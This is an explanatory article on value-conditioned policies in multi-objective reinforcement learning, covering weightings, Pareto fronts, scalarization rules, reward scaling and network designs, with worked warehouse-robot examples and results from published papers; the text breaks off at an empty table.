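# Value-conditioned policies in reinforcement learning and their steerability

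## What a value-conditioned policy is

A value-conditioned policy is a single trained agent that takes as input both an observation of its surroundings and a list of numbers that sets how much each of several rewards matters. When a user changes the numbers, the behaviour should change to match, with no further training. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and in the multi-objective kind, designers keep the rewards for different aims separate instead of adding them into one figure. Each separate reward is an *objective*, and the list of numbers is a *weighting*. Most papers call the weighting a preference vector and the policy preference-conditioned, but "weighting" avoids confusion with preference data, the human comparisons of two outputs that developers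 use to train language models.

Suppose a delivery robot drives from a shelf to a loading dock, and its operator wants it to arrive soon but also to save battery. Speed matters more on a busy morning, and saving energy matters more at night. With a value-conditioned policy, the operator could adjust how much weight the robot gives to each goal.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the robot observes its state s (say, its position and speed), takes an action a (how hard to accelerate) and receives a reward r, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, written π(a | s). The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between zero and one: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024)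 with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The value function V(s) is the return that a policy earns on average from state s onward. The "value" in "value-conditioned" instead means what the user cares about. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Nobody knows these functions exactly in a large problem, so training fits a second network, the critic, to estimate them. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the policy's average from that state.

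Policy-gradient methods run the policy, estimate the advantage of each action it took, and adjust the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used, discourages large policy changes in any single update, which keeps training stable.

### Several objectives at once

All of this assumes a single reward. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) has the same states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, starting conditions and discount factor, but its reward is a vector r = (r₁, …, r_D), with one entry for each of D objectives. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Friedman and Fontaine (2018) built a task very similar to the warehouse robot's, in which a particle must travel along a line to a goal position. The particle receives a speed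 reward of −1 for every step until it arrives and a fuel reward of −|u|, where u is the acceleration it applies.

A policy's return vector, v^π = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], sums each entry of the reward vector separately, giving one expected return per objective. In the example below, the robot has only five policies to choose from, and rewards are not discounted. The numbers are invented and include time and energy, where using less of either is better.

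| Policy | Return vector (speed, energy) | Score at (0.8, 0.2) | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Score at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | (−10, −40) | −16 | −25 | −34 |
| Brisk | (−15, −33) | −18.6 | −24 | −29.4 |
| Steady | (−20, −20) | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Clumsy | (−25, −25) | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Crawl | (−40, −10) | −34 | −25 | −16 |

Steady beats Clumsy on both counts, so no sensible operator would pick Clumsy. The general notion is dominance. One return vector v dominates another, v′, when vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for every objective i and vᵢ > v′ᵢ for at least one. Dominance leaves Sprint and Crawl unranked, since each wins on one objective. The return vectors that no other vector dominates make up the Pareto front:

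F = { v^π : there is no π′ such that v^π′ dominates v^π }

Here the front contains everything except Clumsy. Moving along it, the operator can gain speed only by spending energy.

Choosing a point on the front requires a *scalarization*, a rule that turns a return vector and a weighting into one score. The usual choice is the weighted sum w · v = w₁v₁ + … + w_Dv_D, where the entries of w are non-negative and sum to one. The last three columns of the table apply this sum. Sprint scores highest when speed has 0.8 of the weight, Crawl when speed has 0.2, and Steady in between.

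Brisk is on the Pareto front, but it is not the best policy under any weighting, because weighted sums can miss points where the front bends inward. An operator who only uses weighted sums therefore doesn't need Brisk, only a *convex coverage set*, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighted sum. A set C qualifies if for every w there is a π in C such that w · v^π ≥ w · v^π′ for all policies π′. Sprint, Steady and Crawl form such a set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines both the front and the coverage set as sets of policies, while *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) defines both as sets of returns.

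Different weightings can have the same best choice, which matters when testing such a policy. In the example, Steady is best whenever the weight on speed is between one third and two thirds, so the policy should still choose Steady when the operator moves the dial from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Three ways to serve different users

The simplest approach is to fix the weights w before training. Because a weighted sum is linear, w · E[Σ γᵗrₜ] equals E[Σ γᵗ(w · rₜ)]. The problem therefore becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward w · r, and any standard algorithm can be used. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends a single-policy algorithm when the user's priorities are fully known in advance and unlikely to change.

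Users have to retrain an agent built for one fixed weighting of objectives whenever their preferences change. Friedman and Fontaine give the example of a navigation agent that balances commute time, the price of the route and environmental harm. A user who cares about money one day and time the next would have to retrain it each time. Roijers and colleagues point to a less obvious problem, which is that users have to state their weighting before they have seen the options. People find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives. The survey's example is a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. A planner may be unable to put a number on the view but still be able to compare two finished plans.

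A library of policies avoids both problems. The designer trains several policies in advance and records the return vector v of each. When a user supplies a weighting w, the system runs the policy with the highest w · v. Users who cannot name a weighting can look through the return vectors and pick one. Training a library takes more compute than training a single policy, but the designer only has to do it once.

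Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a small number of policies may cover the infinitely many possible weightings well, and supported this with experiments in two domains, one of them network routing. The robot above needs three policies. The default version of Minecart, a simulated mining task from Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needs seven. These are small problems, though, and Yang and colleagues object that the number of policies can grow significantly with the size of the domain. Training the policies separately also repeats work, because the best policies for two similar weightings often have much in common, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement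 learning*.

The remaining option is a value-conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), which is a single network that takes both the state and the weighting as input. The aim, according to *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to "cover all scalarizations with a single model". Training typically draws a new weighting for each episode and uses it to score the agent's behavior. After training, the user can supply any weighting and change it partway through a run. What the network learns about driving under one weighting is available under all the others.

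A conditioned network needs experience from across the range of weightings it must cover, and Friedman and Fontaine expect the number of samples needed to rise with the number of objectives, since the space of weightings gets bigger. A more serious drawback is that the designer no longer has a table of return vectors. With a library, anyone can check the calculation that leads from a weighting to a behaviour, but a conditioned policy's network performs that step itself and may do so badly.

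Friedman and Fontaine's particle agent is a mild example of a value-conditioned policy performing badly. As the weight on speed rose, the agent reached its goal sooner and, apart from one outlier, burned more fuel, as it should. But when fuel matters a good deal, the best plan is to accelerate as hard as possible, coast, and then brake as hard as possible, and the agent learned to lower its peak acceleration instead. With the entire weight on fuel, the best plan is to stay put, but the agent kept up a small constant acceleration, using fuel without reaching the goal.

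A conditioned network may also score lower than a specialist on the weights the specialist was trained on. *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) measured this gap in the shooting game Doom, where the agent had to balance ammunition, health and the number of monsters killed. Under the standard test weights, a conditioned network trained with randomly drawn weights on these three quantities killed 31.5 monsters per episode, while a specialist trained only on the test weights killed 33.6. When all the weight was put on kills, the conditioned network killed 20.6 and the specialist 11.5. In this one scenario of one game, the conditioned network scored about 6 per cent lower on the specialist's training weights but nearly twice as high on weights the specialist had not been trained on, which is an attractive trade.

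### Other inputs that look similar

Researchers condition policies on many things besides weightings, and the differences affect what counts as success.

The best-known related policy is the goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), where g is a state that the agent should reach, such as a particular loading dock. In the basic version, the reward is 1 when the agent is in state g and 0 otherwise, so an observer can immediately tell whether the agent has succeeded. The goal is also in the same space as the agent's observations, so a network can measure how far the current state is from it. Abels and colleagues point out that a weighting has no such relation to the state. For example, no position in the warehouse is closer than any other to a weight of 0.7 on speed. Dosovitskiy and Koltun use the word "goal" for a vector of weights on measurements, so their goals belong with weightings, though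 they also allowed negative entries for quantities the agent should reduce.

A policy can also take a target return as its input, such as a trip of 20 seconds that uses 20 units of energy. The target may be impossible to reach. No policy in the table achieves (−10, −10), for example, so the designer has to decide what the agent should do when an operator requests it. Weightings avoid this problem because every weighting has at least one best policy among those available.

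Attribute levels also differ from weightings. An instruction such as "drive at one metre per second" or "answer in about fifty words" specifies how much of a property the behaviour should have, so a tester can compare the amount requested with the amount delivered. A weighting specifies only how much the property matters relative to others, and the right amount then depends on what the environment allows. A weight of 0.7 on speed makes Sprint the right choice in this warehouse, but might favour something much slower in one with steep ramps. To judge whether the agent responded correctly, a tester has to know or estimate which trade-offs were possible.

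### A short history

In 2005 Natarajan and Tadepalli studied agents whose priorities shift over time. Their method stored each learned policy with its return vector, and when the weighting changed, it restarted learning from the stored policy that scored best under the new one. By 2012 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli had made the weighting an input by adding it to the state from which a Q-function makes its estimates. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) used goals as inputs in a similar way, with a value function V(s, g) that could generalize to unseen goals, and much later work on weightings borrows from that design. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's Doom agent followed in 2016, though it learned by supervised prediction of future measurements and not from rewards. Deep reinforcement learning methods conditioned on the weighting appeared in 2018 and 2019, with Friedman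 and Fontaine's policy, the Q-network of Abels and colleagues, and the algorithm of Yang and colleagues. From about 2023 researchers took up the same concerns in language models. *Rewarded soups* (2023), for example, interpolates between the parameters of models fine-tuned on different rewards.

Two decades of work have made such policies fairly easy to train, but it is harder to know what a trained policy has learned. de las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that a conditioned agent can do well on the field's standard measures while being insensitive to its weighting. Those measures do not capture *steerability*, which is how reliably a change in the weighting changes behaviour in the intended direction and by the intended amount.

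Anyone who builds or evaluates a value-conditioned policy faces three questions. The first is whether the conditioning generalizes, so that the agent behaves well under weightings absent from training. The second is whether the agent uses the weighting as intended, or instead ignores it or exploits it to collect reward in unintended ways. The third is how far a few numbers can steer an agent built on a language model.

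## Choosing the rewards, their scales and the rule that combines them

These questions only make sense if the weighting has a definite meaning. "Put 0.7 on speed" has none until the designer decides what counts as speed, what units to measure it in, and which scalarization to use. Each decision can change which behaviour is the right response to the same weights.

For example, a warehouse robot is rewarded under objective 1 for the crates it delivers during a shift and under objective 2 for the units of charge left in its battery at the end. It has four policies, each with the same returns on every run: A earns (10, 0), B earns (7, 6), C earns (0, 10) and D earns (4, 7). No policy dominates another.

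### The best response moves in steps

Let w be the weight on crates and 1 − w the weight on charge. The weighted sums are 10w for A, 6 + w for B, 10 − 10w for C and 7 − 3w for D. C scores highest when w is below 4/11 (about 0.36), B when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3. D never scores highest, because it beats B only when w is below 1/4 and beats C only when w is above 3/7.

A perfect value-conditioned policy is therefore a step function of its weighting, with flat stretches like the one where Steady was best in the earlier example. As the weight rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the robot should switch from B to A, giving up all six units of charge for three more crates. A task with thousands of possible policies still has these steps, though they may be too short to notice.

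Some training methods assume that behaviour changes more smoothly with the weighting. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes the difference in behaviour between two nearby weightings to be proportional to the distance between them. The penalty is meant to prevent collapse, a failure in which different weightings produce nearly the same behaviour. But B is the right answer for every weighting from 0.36 to 0.67, and the penalty would push the robot away from it in that range.

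### Units, scales and overlapping rewards

Suppose the designer counts boxes instead of crates, with ten boxes to a crate. Objective 1 is now ten times larger, so A earns (100, 0), B (70, 6), C (0, 10) and D (40, 7). The robot has the same options as before, but the weight on objective 1 at which B gives way to A drops from 0.67 to 0.17, and the weight at which C gives way to B drops from 0.36 to 0.05. An operator who asks for equal weights used to get B and now gets A.

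If the designer multiplies objective 1 by k, a weight of w on that objective has the same effect as a weight of kw / (kw + 1 − w) had before. With k = 10, a setting of 0.5 acts like the old 0.91, and an operator who wants the effect of the old 0.5 has to choose 0.09. If training draws weightings evenly across the range, A is now the best choice for five in six of them, so the robot gets little practice at anything else. There is still no weighting that selects D, because rescaling an objective does not change which points a weighted sum can select.

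The usual remedy is to normalize each reward, rescaling it by how much it varies. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) standardize each objective with the mean and standard deviation of the rewards collected so far. Ambadkar and colleagues also normalize each objective separately. Whether the designer counts crates or boxes then makes no difference. But the weights now apply to standardized quantities, so the exchange rate between crates and charge depends on what the robot did during training. If it mostly stands idle at first, deliveries vary little and each crate counts for a lot. Once it delivers regularly, each crate counts for less, so the meaning of a 0.5 weight changes during training.

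Subtracting the mean can also remove a reward's incentive. In Friedman and Fontaine's particle task, the speed reward was −1 on every step until arrival. Subtracting the mean would make it zero on every step, so it would no longer penalize the agent for taking longer.

The choice of objectives matters as much as their scales. The designer might add a third objective, "low electricity use", that measures the same thing as remaining charge. Equal weights of one third each would then put two thirds of the total weight on charge, and the best policy would change from B to C.

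Overlap in real tasks is harder to spot. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues trained a simulated household robot to find objects while balancing five objectives, including time efficiency and safety. When they gave time efficiency four times the weight of every other objective, episodes lasted 51.8 steps on average. When they gave safety that priority instead, episodes lasted 51.9 steps and the time-efficiency score was identical, while the safety score rose only from 0.77 to 0.83. A short search leaves fewer chances to bump into things, which probably explains much of the overlap. Raising the weight on safety therefore partly encouraged the robot to give up early. Short searches also find fewer objects, and the success rate was 0.50 with safety first, against 0.60 with equal weights.

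Some nonlinear effects belong inside a reward rather than in the rule that combines rewards. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits an obstacle. The risk of injury grows faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. A reward that summed the forces would treat the two as equal. If the designer converts each impact into an injury risk and makes that risk a separate reward, a weighted sum can combine it with the other rewards.

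### Rules that can reach D

An operator might well want D. If four crates have to go out today and the night shift needs seven units of charge, only D meets both requirements, but no weighted sum will select it.

An operator can get around this by mixing policies at random. If the robot runs B with probability 0.6 and C otherwise, it averages (4.2, 7.6), which is better than D on both objectives. Any probability of B between 4/7 and 3/4 also beats D. An operator who runs hundreds of shifts should prefer the mix, but it doesn't help an operator with a single shift, who gets either seven crates with too little charge or no crates.

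Another way is to change the rule. The Tchebycheff rule (also spelled Chebyshev) starts from an ideal point z, a return vector at least as good as the best available on every objective. It judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from that point, and the smallest such shortfall wins:

minimize over policies: maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)

With the ideal point at (10, 10) and weights of (0.3, 0.7), the largest weighted shortfalls are 7 for A, 2.8 for B, 3 for C and 2.1 for D, so this rule selects D. A weighted sum with the same rewards and weights selects C. Under the shortfall rule, D stays best for weights on crates from 0.23 to 0.40. The response still moves in steps because there are only four policies to choose from, but D is now one of the policies that can be selected. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025)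 builds this kind of rule into a training algorithm.

The effect of a weighting also depends on the ideal point. If the designer believes that 20 crates are possible and moves the point to (20, 10), the same weights select B. The rule also considers only the worst shortfall, so a policy earning (3, 7) would tie with D at 2.1, even though D delivers one more crate for the same charge.

A strict priority order needs no weights. The designer ranks the objectives, compares policies on the most important one, and looks at the next only to break ties. Putting crates first selects A, and putting charge first selects C. This suits a firm that will not trade any safety for profit. It is too rigid for most trade-offs, because with crates first, one extra crate outweighs any amount of charge. It also gives the user of a two-objective system only two settings. Adding a minimum requirement makes the order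 more flexible. For example, "Keep at least seven units of charge, then deliver as many crates as possible" selects D. But the designer has to choose the minimum, and may choose one that no policy can meet.

### Average outcomes and single runs

An operator may care about the average over many runs or about each run separately, as the random mix showed. Let G be the return vector of one run and u the rule that scores it. The scalarized expected return, u(E[G]), is the score of the average return vector. The expected scalarized return, E[u(G)], is the average of the scores of individual runs. The table gives both for the Tchebycheff rule with weights (0.3, 0.7) and ideal point (10, 10). Higher is better for the weighted sum, and lower is better for the shortfalls.

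| Policy | Average return | Weighted sum | Largest shortfall of the average return | Average of each run's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | (7, 6) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C | (0, 10) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | (4, 7) | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B 60%, C 40% | (4.2, 7.6) | 6.58 | 1.74 | 2.88 |

A weighted sum is linear, so it gives the same result whether it is applied to the average over runs or to each run before averaging. Under the Tchebycheff rule, the mix is the best option if the average counts, but worse than both D and B if each run counts. Roijers and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one policy averages 50 per cent more than another on both objectives but scores zero in every episode.

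Mertens and colleagues illustrate the two situations with a company that edits many videos on its servers each day and a patient who will have a treatment once. The company can judge a policy by its average power use and delay, but the average outcome matters little to the patient. They also argue that one problem can involve both situations. An employer who schedules work with toxic substances has to limit each worker's dose per day, per month and over several years, and the harm is non-linear in the dose on each timescale. Existing methods optimize for one timescale at a time.

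Scoring single runs also makes training harder. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which writes the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that a non-linear rule does not distribute over that sum, so the equation fails. The robot's best next move depends on what it has already earned. From the same position, it should save charge if it has delivered seven crates but start delivering if it has delivered none. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a version of the equation that includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. This makes the problem larger, because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of position, time and accumulated reward.

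### Smoothing the steps

If policies are judged by their average returns and may act at random, the set of attainable average returns is convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for problems with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and an infinite horizon. The front therefore cannot bend inward, and every point on it is optimal for some weighted sum. D is no longer on the front because mixes of B and C dominate it.

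In practice, weighted sums still reach only the corners. When w is exactly 4/11, B, C and all their mixes tie at about 6.36, and the algorithm may return any of them. Even a tiny change in w breaks the tie in favour of B or C. Lu and colleagues add that these jumps make training unstable, because a network conditioned on the weighting has to fit a target that changes abruptly.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, CAPQL, adds a bonus to every objective at every step, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. The entropy is larger when the policy spreads probability more evenly across actions. This bonus rounds off the corners of the front. They proved that each positive weighting then has exactly one best return vector, that this vector varies continuously with the weighting, and that the weightings together cover the whole rounded front.

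Suppose the robot picks one of its four policies at the start of a shift and receives the bonus for that single choice. Its best strategy is to pick each policy with probability proportional to exp(score/α). At w = 0.3 and α = 1, it picks C 52 per cent of the time, B 26, D 21 and A 1. These shares change gradually as w rises, so the steps disappear. But at w = 0.3 the average weighted score falls from 7.0 to 6.6, and the robot uses D on a fifth of its shifts, although D is never the best policy under a weighted sum. With α = 0.1, the robot picks C 99.9 per cent of the time, and the step is almost as sharp as before.

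Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with four values of α. Larger values made learning faster and steadier, but the largest, 0.8, reduced final performance.

Kubo and colleagues get continuity from the scoring rule instead. They use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule, which takes all the shortfalls into account but gives the largest the most influence:

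u(v, w) = −τ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) / τ )

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Tchebycheff rule. Large values of τ bring it close to a weighted sum. The effect of a weighting therefore also depends on τ. With weights of (0.3, 0.7) and the ideal point at (10, 10), D is the best of the four fixed policies at τ = 1, and C is at τ = 10.

Their theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, where policies may randomize and the rule is applied to the average return. They proved that every weighting with no zero entries has a unique optimal return vector, which lies on the Pareto front, and that every point on the front is optimal for some such weighting. They also proved that the optimal return vector is a Lipschitz-continuous function of the weighting, meaning that the returns change by at most a constant times the change in the weighting. This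 last result requires every weight to be at least some fixed positive number and the ideal point to lie strictly above every attainable return.

Maximizing u is the same as minimizing Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/τ). Each term curves strictly upward in its own vᵢ, so the sum is strictly convex and has only one minimum on a convex set, which proves uniqueness. The continuity result holds with L = U/μ because the curvature is at least some μ and the slope changes by at most U per unit of weighting. The bound on the curvature shrinks roughly with the square of δ, so the weights need a minimum.

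In the warehouse, with τ = 1 and the ideal point at (11, 11), the best average return stays at C until the weight on crates reaches about 0.17. It then moves gradually through mixes of C and B, stays at B from about 0.50 to 0.59, and moves gradually to A, which it reaches at about 0.84. The return no longer jumps, but it is still flat over some ranges of the weight. Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.31 moves the average return from (3.30, 8.11) to (3.52, 7.99). The constant in the proof is far too loose to predict a change this small. For weights of at least 0.1 it is about 65 million, which would allow the same increase in weight to move the returns by several hundred thousand. The theorem therefore rules out jumps but gives no useful estimate of how sensitive the returns are to the weight.

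The theorem also describes the best attainable returns, not what a trained network will do. Kubo and colleagues give an exact algorithm for small problems. Its score approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/k after k steps, and its policy varies continuously with the weighting at every step. They prove nothing about the neural-network version, which must estimate the ideal point from data and can draw training weightings arbitrarily close to zero.

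Its results are good on hypervolume, the size of the region of return space that a set of policies dominates, and less clear on expected utility, the average score over a range of weightings. Across eight benchmark tasks, its average rank among six methods was 1.75 for hypervolume, against 4.25 for a weighted-sum baseline. For expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

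### Where the weighting comes from

Even once the rewards, scales and rule are chosen, few users could say whether they want a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on crates. Hwang and colleagues tried three ways of inferring a user's weights for a household robot that was already trained. All three keep the policy fixed and search only for the few weights it takes as input.

In the first, the user demonstrates one task by steering the robot, and the system looks for the weighting under which the trained policy would most probably have taken the same actions. In the second, the user compares examples of the robot's behaviour, and each answer rules out part of the range of weightings. In the third, the user describes the situation in words ("my kid is asleep") and a language model, ChatGPT, proposes the weights.

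The paper compares each result with weightings set by human experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical weightings. Five participants also saw pairs of runs generated for different scenarios and chose which run suited a given scenario. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

| Method | Similarity to the experts' weighting | Win rate with participants |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
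| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of pairs of runs | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Language, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing small groups of runs worked best. In each of the 25 questions, the user saw two runs made under one weighting and two made under another, which makes the difference easier to see. The estimate was much better than with the 50 single comparisons, although the user watched 100 runs in both cases.

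Whether a similarity score of 0.7 is impressive depends on how lopsided the experts' weightings were. With five objectives, guessing equal weights scores 0.80 against a weighting that gives one objective four times the weight of each of the others, and 0.45 against one that puts all the weight on a single objective. Language scored lower on similarity than the demonstration but did better with participants. With five participants, that may be chance, but it could also be due to flat stretches, where different weightings produce the same behaviour and a wrong weighting can therefore still give the right behaviour.

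Flat stretches also limit what a demonstration can reveal. A user who demonstrates B in the warehouse shows only that the weight on crates is between 0.36 and 0.67. A user who prefers D to both B and C implies a weight below 1/4 by the first preference and above 3/7 by the second. These preferences are sensible, but a system that assumes a weighted sum will treat them as contradictory and settle on a weighting that selects an option other than D. Hwang and colleagues assume linear preferences that stay fixed over time, and name relaxing this as future work.

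Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons to learn the rewards themselves. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a weighting, and decides which stretch is better under that weighting. The system fits a vector-valued reward r̂ so that the predicted probability of preferring stretch 1 to stretch 0 is

exp(w · R̂₁) / ( exp(w · R̂₀) + exp(w · R̂₁) )

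where R̂ is the discounted sum of r̂ over a stretch. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. A value-conditioned policy then trains on r̂ in place of a hand-written reward.

On three benchmark tasks, this policy's expected utility was close to that of a policy trained on the true rewards, though its hypervolume was lower on the task where rewards were rare. On a simulated highway, it scored higher than the policy trained on the true rewards on both measures. Mu and colleagues prove that such comparisons can recover the front, assuming that the best policy for any weighting remains best for all weightings within some fixed distance. This assumption holds well inside a range of weightings that share the same best policy, but fails near the edge of the range, where the best policy changes. In the warehouse, for example, C is best at a weight of 0.36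 and B at 0.37.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. It never contradicted itself, and in every round of feedback it labelled 300 pairs under ten weightings each, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. The results show that consistent and plentiful comparisons contain enough information to train on. It is doubtful that people could supply them, both because so many are needed and because each one is hard to make. To say which of two shifts is better "with 0.3 on crates", a person must already know how many units of charge a crate is worth at that weighting.

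## Building the network and training it across weightings

Once the weighting has a definite meaning, the designer needs a network that turns it into behaviour. The weighting is an awkward input. In one common benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot, the network receives 348 numbers describing the body and only two weights. The weights stay fixed for a whole episode while the other inputs change, yet a slightly different weighting can require a different plan from the first step.

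### Where the weighting enters the network

The simplest design appends the weights to the observation, so the network processes them like any other input. Abels and colleagues instead fed the weights only to the output layers. Their Minecart agent receives a picture of the mine, and several layers reduce it to a list of features before the network uses the weights. Those layers can be the same for every weighting because the position of a mine doesn't depend on the price of ore.

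Mikhail Terekhov and Caglar Gulcehre compared three more elaborate designs in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The multi-body network has a separate first layer for each objective and mixes their outputs in proportion to the weights:

features = MLP( Σᵢ wᵢ φ(Wᵢs + bᵢ) )

Here s is the state, φ is a simple non-linear function, and MLP is an ordinary stack of layers. With all the weight on speed, only the speed layer contributes. Terekhov and Gulcehre first tried mixing at the network's output instead, by interpolating between the action scores for each objective, but found this too inflexible.

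The merge network passes the state and the weighting through one layer each and multiplies the results entry by entry, so the weighting can scale individual features up or down. The third design is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. Here it takes the weighting as input and generates the final layer of the policy.

The table shows their results on Minecart and Reacher. In Reacher, a robot arm has four objectives, each based on the distance from its tip to a different target. All three versions used the same training algorithm, and the figures are averages over five runs.

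| Architecture | Minecart hypervolume | Minecart expected utility | Reacher hypervolume (tens of millions) | Reacher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-body | 132.7 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 19.1 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 | 0.18 | 2.45 | 17.3 |
| Merge | 84.2 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 21.7 |

The merge network ranked last on Minecart and first on Reacher, although the hypervolume ranges on Reacher overlap. A designer who chose an architecture based on only one of these tasks could easily make a poor choice for the other.

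Hypernetworks have since become more ambitious. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, generate every parameter of the policy from the weighting w:

θ(w) = M f(w) + b

A small network f turns the weighting into a list of features, a matrix M maps these to policy parameters, and b is a set of parameters that all weightings share. A second hypernetwork does the same for the critic. On five simulated robots, this system reached a larger hypervolume than AMOR, a single conditioned network of similar size. Its hypervolume was about twice AMOR's on Walker but only negligibly larger on Cheetah, a two-legged runner. AMOR learned faster on Cheetah. The two systems also train differently, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference in hypervolume.

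Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *MOCHA*, training a hypernetwork and an ordinary network with appended inputs using the same loss, total number of parameters and three billion simulation steps. The hypernetwork's hypervolume was 28 per cent larger on Cheetah and 5 to 6 per cent larger on Walker. On Cheetah, the ordinary network did about as well at jumping and saving energy but failed to learn to run fast. The hypernetwork also trained in a third of the time, because it runs only once per episode and a small policy network runs at each step, whereas the ordinary network has to run in full at every step. The extra inputs included six measurements of the robot's body as well as the weights, so the advantage may be smaller when only the weights vary.

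Generating parameters can also produce poor policies. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, blended the generated parameters with those of an ordinary policy trained alongside the hypernetwork. Without the blending, hypervolume fell on all five robot tasks, from 8.63 million to 1.39 million on Ant, a four-legged robot. The blended version clearly beat PD-MORL, a conditioned network without a hypernetwork, only on Ant, and the unblended version did worse than PD-MORL on every task.

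The later systems work without blending, possibly because of how they are initialized. Madabushi and colleagues set M to zero at the start of training, so every weighting initially produces the same policy, b, and differences grow only as they prove useful in training.

### What the critic should predict

Most of these systems have the critic predict a separate value for each objective, giving a vector V(s, w), and apply the weights afterwards, rather than having it predict the weighted score directly. The critic then learns from each reward in its own units, and one recorded step can be used to train on many weightings because the rewards do not depend on the weights.

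The critic needs the weighting as an input even when its outputs are unweighted. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that the policy depends on the weighting, so future returns do too. In the warehouse example, a robot at the start of its shift will deliver ten crates if the weight on crates is 0.9 and none if it is 0.1. A critic given only the robot's position has to predict a number in between, perhaps five. Every action then looks about five crates better than expected at 0.9 and about five worse at 0.1. Errors this large hide the differences between actions. They also bias training wherever the critic's estimate replaces rewards that the robot has not yet collected.

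Learning the best achievable value of each objective separately and adding these up with the user's weights can overestimate the score that a single policy can reach. Each value is calculated as if the robot will pursue only that objective from then on. In the warehouse, the best policy for crates delivers ten and the best for charge saves ten units, so at equal weights this method predicts a score of 10, although the best real policy, B, scores 6.5. Abels and colleagues tried this method and found that it worked only when one objective far outweighed the rest.

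### Learning action values for many weightings

Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of each action. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and reuses it during training. A delayed copy of the network, Q⁻, computes the targets so that they don't shift with every update.

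In the conditioned network of Abels and colleagues, Q(s, a, w) is a vector with one value per objective. For a step from state s to state s′ with reward vector r, the target under weighting w is

y(w) = r + γ Q⁻(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximizes w · Q(s′, a, w)

The weighting thus has two roles. It is an input to the network, and it decides which next action counts as best. For each stored step, the method computes this target twice, once for the weighting currently in force and once for a random one that the agent met earlier:

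loss = ½ ( |y(w_now) − Q(s, a, w_now)| + |y(w_past) − Q(s, a, w_past)| )

The first term helps the agent adapt quickly when the user changes the weights, and the second keeps it from forgetting what it learned under earlier weights.

Abels and colleagues tested both terms on Minecart, with weights that either jumped every 50,000 steps or drifted to a new setting over ten episodes. The table gives the average regret, the gap between the best possible weighted score and the agent's, so lower is better.

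| Method | Sudden changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
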